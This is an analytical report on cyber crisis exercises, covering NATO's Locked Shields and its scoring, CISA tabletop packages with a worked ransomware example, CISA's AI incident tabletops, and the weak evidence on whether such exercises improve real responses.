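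Besides the technical work, teams face tasks in digital forensics, international law, public communication and national decision-making. These tasks could conflict in an attack on the new election system. Suppose the red team gets into the voter register. Technicians want to reinstall the server at once, but the forensic specialists want to copy it first, because reinstalling destroys the evidence of what the intruder did. The lawyers need that evidence to say whether another state is responsible and what Berylia may lawfully do about it. Reporters are already asking whether the vote is safe. If the press officer says yes and the forensic team then finds altered records, people will have less reason to believe the next statement. Someone must also decide whether voting continues.

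CCDCOE redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, according to its *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). Presumably, a team that loses a service and quickly restores it scores higher than one that never recovers. CCDCOE did not say whether "collaboration" means helping rival teams or working well within one's own. Rewarding help for rival teams would bring Locked Shields closer to Cyber Coalition.

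### AI in attack and defense

In 2025, CCDCOE added cloud infrastructure, injects about quantum computing and "AI-driven narratives" to Locked Shields. In 2026 it said its partners in industry and universities had helped integrate AI across key components of the exercise. Afterward, CCDCOE's director, Tõnis Saar, urged teams to turn the lessons into real training, "all the more so as AI continues to transform both" attack and defense. He did not say how much AI had helped either side.

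An attacker with capable AI agents can try many more routes into a network at once, so a red team that works by hand may give defenders too easy a test. Blue teams can use AI to sort alerts, a task that overwhelms people when an attack arrives every few minutes. CCDCOE could run the same attacks against teams with and without AI tools and publish the difference in results without exposing anyone's real network. Its offensive exercise, Crossed Swords, brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak into training for joint cyber and physical operations in November 2026, according to Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*.

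A smaller NATO exercise, held in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in June 2026, produced a clearer result. Over three days, teams defended a fictional state, Perantsa, against attacks on critical infrastructure combined with AI-generated disinformation. They narrowly won, protecting critical systems in two of three scenarios, according to an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, that Amoussou cites. The exercise also exposed weaknesses against hybrid attacks that use AI. The result is public, including the scenario the defenders lost, but three scenarios are too few to measure anyone's readiness.

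### What a score can say about learning

A rising Locked Shields score does not necessarily mean that a country has become better at defending itself, although scoring every team every year seems to offer the fixed measure that Cyber Storm lacks. The highest-scoring teams of the last two editions show one reason why. The 2026 column is in order of rank, but CCDCOE did not number its 2025 list.

| 2025 | 2026 |
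|---|---|
| Germany and Singapore | Latvia and Singapore |
| Poland and France | Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland |
| Italy, Slovenia and the United States (Colorado National Guard) | France and Sweden |

Singapore, Germany and France appear in both columns, each time with different partners. Germany and Singapore separated after 2025 and took the top two places in 2026 with new teammates. This consistency suggests that all three countries strengthen their teams. But each team is ranked as a whole, so outsiders can't tell how much each country contributed. Latvia may have improved a great deal, found a strong partner, or both.

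The teams also differ from the staff who guard each country's networks on an ordinary day, so a country that gathers its best people for a week in April may still have vacancies at its water utilities. Singapore's contingent included reservists and two defense research organizations, according to the defense ministry's announcement, *Digital and Intelligence Service Concludes Participation in Multinational Exercise Locked Shields 2026* (MINDEF, 2026). Seven employees of the Latvian telecommunications group LMT defended for the joint Latvia-Singapore team, and two more worked for the organizers, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026). NATO's own experts also play in a merged team, and in 2026 they joined Norway and Iceland, according to NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026).

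The mixture of civilian and military participants may be the most useful thing about the exercise. Singapore included officials from its home affairs ministry, energy regulator and communications regulator for the first time. These agencies would have to work with the military in a real attack on the power grid, and some of their officials have now practised doing so. That practice would benefit Singapore regardless of where its team ranked.

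Teams can also get better at the exercise itself. They know the date, they know that attacks will come, and returning players know roughly what kind of network to expect. Teams from universities, industry and the defense community can also take part in an official preliminary run in March, the Partners' Run. A joint team from the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won it for the second year in a row (University of Tartu, 2026). Some of the skills teams practice, such as dividing up tasks quickly, are useful anywhere. But treating every odd signal as an attack, which works in Locked Shields, will work badly at a company where almost every odd signal is harmless.

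The contest also changes from year to year. CCDCOE altered the scoring in 2025, added the election system in 2026, and had 17 teams in one year and 16 in the next. The changes are sensible because a static exercise would soon train people for old attacks. But a team can then earn more points because the new rules suit it better, or fewer because the attacks got harder. Comparing ranks avoids some of this problem, since all teams in a given year face the same exercise, but a team can also rise in the ranking because the others got worse.

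Officials sometimes claim more than exercise results support. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform concluded that Locked Shields 2026 "confirms" Romania's ability to train and keep specialists who can work at the highest level of NATO cooperation. Romania's team, which it shared with Ukraine and Moldova, did not reach the top three, and the article doesn't include its score. Taking part shows that Romania has people willing and able to compete, but it is little evidence of how well they would protect a Romanian hospital.

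Participants report learning from the exercise. Major Ronalds Mandelis, who commands the Latvian unit in the winning team, said it had given his unit new knowledge and professional growth. His Singaporean counterpart, Joel Fong, said it had sharpened his defenders' skills and their work with other agencies. Both are in a good position to judge, but they were speaking as winners in an official announcement and were unlikely to criticise the exercise there.

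CCDCOE says the ranking was never the main purpose of Locked Shields. In 2025 it said that scoring helps to measure and motivate performance, but that the goal is stronger and more collaborative defense across borders. Dan Ungureanu, who directed the exercise in both years, also emphasized trust and a shared understanding of resilience. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Locked Shields as a ranking of national defenses, and scoring does make people try harder. But if the purpose is trust and cooperation, the organizers need evidence other than the names of the winners to show that these have improved.

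They could collect some of it cheaply. The response timing that Kathy Hsu proposed for joint exercises would suit Locked Shields particularly well, because the red team knows exactly when it broke in. CCDCOE could keep a few attacks the same each year, without telling the teams which, and record how long each team takes to notice the intruder, remove it and restore the service. Six months later, it could give the same test to players and to similar colleagues who did not take part. Romania's cybersecurity agency plans to pass on the lessons of 2026 to public administration and operators of essential services, and testing the people it trains would come even closer to measuring how much the exercise helps a country.

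## Tabletop exercises for single organizations: CISA's packages and the evidence that they help

Most organizations will never take part in Locked Shields or Cyber Storm. If they rehearse for a cyber crisis at all, they are more likely to do it in a meeting room with their own staff. Grance and colleagues wrote an early guide to such exercises, published in 2006 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). DHS sponsored the guide, which came out seven months after Cyber Storm I, but it covers only exercises for single organizations. In a summary that December, NIST (2006) emphasized exercises that an organization could manage as part of its ordinary IT planning.

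A company that followed the guide still had to write its own scenario. CISA now offers more than 100 free scenarios as Tabletop Exercise Packages. Each package has a situation manual with a scenario, background information and discussion questions, which planners can use "with minor editing", according to CISA (2023). It also includes an invitation letter, slides, handbooks for the people who plan, lead and evaluate the exercise, a feedback form, and a template for the after-action report and improvement plan.

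CISA lists cyber scenarios for ransomware, phishing, insider threats and attacks on industrial control systems, with versions for elections, local governments, ports, water utilities and health care. Other packages cover physical dangers such as bombs, drones and gunmen. A third group combines the two, with a cyberattack that causes physical damage or a physical attack that disrupts computer systems. The questions in the packages cover the period before an attack, the response and the recovery.

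The editing matters more than "minor" suggests. CISA can supply a plausible attack, but it can't know details such as a company's only backup expert being on leave every August. If a planner changes only the name on the cover, participants will probably just discuss cybersecurity in general.

### A ransomware tabletop from start to finish

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organization's files and demand money to unlock them. The 300-employee dairy in this example and the details of its exercise are hypothetical.

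Seven people sit at the table: the chief executive, the plant manager, the heads of IT, finance and personnel, the lawyer, and the press officer. A facilitator reads out the injects and asks questions, and an evaluator takes notes. The exercise lasts two hours. The chief executive has agreed to say little for the first half hour, because the others would otherwise wait for her to decide.

The first inject is set at 5:40 on a Monday morning. The night supervisor reports that the ordering computers show a ransom demand, but the pasteurizers still work. The head of IT wants to disconnect the plant from the office network before the infection spreads. The plant manager objects that production will stop without the day's schedule, and 40,000 liters of milk will spoil. When the facilitator asks which of them may decide, it turns out that each believed they had the authority. The incident response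 plan assigns it to "the incident lead" but doesn't name anyone. The facilitator then asks who would decide at 5:40, when neither of them is at work, and no one can answer.

By 10:30, in the second inject, the attackers have sent proof that they copied the payroll records, and a supermarket chain asks whether it can safely keep exchanging orders with the dairy. The group has to work out whom to notify. The lawyer says state laws will probably require the company to tell its employees, and perhaps state officials. The head of finance remembers that the insurer wants a call before the company hires outside help, but the policy and the insurer's emergency number are on a locked server. Nobody is sure whether to report the attack to the FBI, CISA or both.

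The third inject moves to Tuesday afternoon. The attackers want $600,000 by Thursday, and IT estimates that restoring everything from backups will take nine days. The head of finance points out that nine days without sales would cost more than the ransom. The lawyer replies that payment could be illegal if the attackers are under US sanctions, and that they might publish the payroll records anyway. The head of IT admits that nobody has ever restored all the systems at once, so "nine days" is a guess. The group can leave open whether to pay, but it has to settle who would decide, whether the board must approve, and what they would need to know first.

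The evaluator doesn't grade individuals. She writes down what people decided, how long it took and where they departed from the plan. Her note on the first inject reads: "Eleven minutes on who may disconnect the plant. Two people claimed the authority. Plan names neither. Nobody on the night shift has it." She also records that the head of personnel had everyone's home number on paper, which is worth copying. The first note becomes a line in the improvement plan:

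| Finding | Correction | Owner | Due | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the night shift may disconnect the plant | Give the night supervisor written authority to do so without asking first | Plant manager | April 30 | Call the night shift unannounced in May and ask who would decide |

The last column is the follow-up check that FEMA asks for.

### CISA's tabletops on AI incidents

CISA has also used tabletop exercises to develop a new procedure. On 13 June 2024 it held the federal government's first tabletop with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to CISA's press release. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose the scenario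 at the time but later posted it for others to use.

An AI incident makes it harder to know whom to call. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant starts showing patients one another's records. The hospital sees the complaints, the software company that sold the assistant has the assistant's logs, and a third company built the underlying model. None of them alone can tell whether this is an attack or a fault, and each may hesitate to share its data with the others.

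CISA wanted to know what information companies and governments should share in such a case, and it used what it learned to write a draft playbook. AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI tested the draft in a second exercise later in 2024, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In January 2025, CISA published the finished playbook, a guide to voluntary sharing that covers what a company can usefully report about an AI incident and what CISA may do with the report.

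Testing a correction before publishing it is better practice than anything in the audit of the first Cyber Storms. But CISA's account of the series gives the two exercises' objectives and no results, so outsiders can't tell what the second one changed. The playbook also assumes that CISA will be at the center of the response, yet in November 2026 the White House had an AI task force that didn't include CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result.

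### How strong the evidence is

The easiest evidence to collect is participants' opinions, which CISA gathers with a feedback form. Like the testimonials for Cyber Storm, good ratings are weak evidence of how well an organization will handle the next attack. The managers of the dairy might rate their exercise very highly because it exposed a serious problem, and then not fix it.

Researchers could learn more by testing people before and after an exercise, and ideally again some months later, but they seldom do. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a survey of 140 academic papers with a detailed review of 14, found that most of the exercises studied did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned.

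*Scenario-based incident response training* (Angafor, Yevseyeva and Maglaras, 2023) is typical of the available evidence. It describes a virtual tabletop on incident response and disaster recovery that two Thames Valley Police staff designed and ran at one large organization. Angafor and colleagues judged such exercises valuable for raising awareness among senior leaders, managers and IT staff. Their account can help other planners run an exercise, but it covers only one organization and has no comparison group, so it can't show that the exercise improved later responses.

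Companies that sell insurance or security products have produced the largest numbers. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2025) compared organizations' security practices with their record of incidents. Organizations that regularly held tabletops and response drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. If 100 of every 1,000 organizations that don't rehearse had such an event, 87 of every 1,000 that do would have one.

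This result is odd, because a tabletop rehearses what happens after attackers get in and doesn't fix weaknesses such as bad passwords. Rehearsed teams may contain some intrusions before they become "material", and an exercise may persuade managers to pay for better defenses. But an organization that holds regular exercises probably also has more security staff, newer equipment and a chief executive who cares about security, so it would have fewer serious incidents even without the exercises. The 13% also covers tabletops and drills together, so the tabletops' share could be close to zero.

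IBM's annual study of breach costs, produced with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, has the same problem. The 2023 edition reported that breaches cost organizations with high levels of response planning and testing $1.49 million less than those with low levels. That figure also includes the effects of any other differences between the two groups.

The 2026 edition shows how much this can matter. It covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), companies that used AI and automation extensively in security had costs $1.93 million lower than companies that used none. But IBM also estimated the separate effects of 30 factors, and the largest saving was $253,805,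 for building security checks into software development, according to Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means*. So AI and automation saved less than that by this method, at most about an eighth of the $1.93 million. Part of the gap arises because the first method compares heavy users with non-users, but much of it probably comes from heavy users' other advantages. The $1.49 million saving for planning and testing may well shrink in the same way if its effect is estimated separately.

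If rehearsed response plans were among the 30 factors, they too saved less than $253,805, or about 5% of the average cost of a breach. That would still be a large saving for a two-hour exercise. The study could understate the benefit because it included only organizations that had a breach, which leaves out companies whose practiced teams stopped an attack early.

Public reviews of real attacks come closest to showing whether exercises help, because they describe what organizations did during an attack. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of the hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service. The UK's National Audit Office found that the health department had a response plan but had not tested it locally. Because the health service had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, and communication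 suffered. After a ransomware attack in October 2023, the British Library advised other institutions to practice for losing all their systems at once as well as for losing single ones.

A tabletop is meant to find these failures, which makes the reviews more persuasive than a correlation. But the reviews are one-sided, because auditors investigate disasters, and a missing exercise is an obvious thing to blame afterward. Organizations that coped well seldom get a public review, whether or not they had rehearsed.

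A controlled study would avoid most of these problems. CISA accepts requests for exercises, so it could randomly choose half of the applicants to receive tabletops first, then give all of them the same unannounced test six months later. Any difference in budget between the two groups would then be due to chance. None of the studies above does anything like this. There may be smaller trials, perhaps with students, but no well-known trial measures how organizations respond to an attack.

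### The dispute over realism

Some practitioners doubt that talking is the right kind of practice. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that leaders can't learn from plans and checklists how their people will perform when an attacker does something unexpected. They want regular hands-on exercises, with comparable tasks each time so that a manager can see whether an analyst has become faster and more accurate. They don't single out tabletops, but the objection applies fully to them. The dairy's head of IT could say "we restore from backup" every January, even though the backup might never have worked.

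CISA itself describes tabletops as "not a test of detailed response procedures" in its *CTEP Welcome Letter* (2020), and says they concentrate on coordination. Defenders of the format add that many responses fail for non-technical reasons. Kathy Hsu, in her FedScoop commentary, imagines an analyst who detects a stolen account but doesn't know who can approve disabling it. A discussion can find that gap cheaply, with no risk of knocking out a real service. She would use tabletops to settle responsibilities and then hands-on exercises to test the agreed response. Wilkes also finds both valuable in *Incident Response Simulations vs Exercise*, though it was written for SANS, a company with a commercial interest in training.

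In August 2026 CISA published results from a test in which its red team attacked two organizations at the same time, a water utility and an organization in the government services sector. Both had requested the attacks, and the red team used nearly identical methods on each.

At the government organization, the red team reached sensitive business systems and cloud services without the defenders noticing. The security tools produced alerts, but these were mixed in with thousands of false alarms. By then the red team was reading the security staff's e-mail and could see the alerts arrive and nobody respond. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA also blamed "organizational silos".

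The water utility's staff isolated the first three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the test, insiders who knew about it had to give the red team access to another machine. From there, serious weaknesses let the red team take full control of the network and every employee's cloud email, but the defenders caught them again as they approached the systems that control the water.

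A tabletop would almost certainly have missed the government organization's main problem. The facilitator would have opened with an inject such as "your monitoring system reports suspicious activity", and everyone would have discussed what to do next. In reality, the response never reached that point. A discussion also couldn't have produced the utility's times of 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

But a tabletop might have shown that staff at the government organization were also unsure who had authority to act, a problem described in WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), an analysis by the water sector's information sharing center. The utility had empowered its defenders to act quickly, and they knew what normal activity on their network looked like. A two-hour discussion can settle who has authority to act, but it can't teach staff to recognize normal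 network activity.

WaterISAC adds that the utility did not owe its success to a bigger budget. The center represents water utilities and had reason to be pleased, but if it is right, spending doesn't explain everything and may confound the Marsh McLennan and IBM figures somewhat less than it appears to. Two volunteers are too few to establish this. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether either organization had ever held a tabletop, so the results show the limits of discussion but not whether it helped the utility.

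Few organizations can count on being tested by CISA's red team, which has rarely published reports since its first in 2023 and lost contractors in 2025. They can still test some of what a tabletop exercise leaves untested. The dairy could time how long it takes to restore one important system from its backups on a quiet Sunday. Its head of IT could also set off a harmless alert one evening, without warning the people on duty, and time how long it takes for someone to call.
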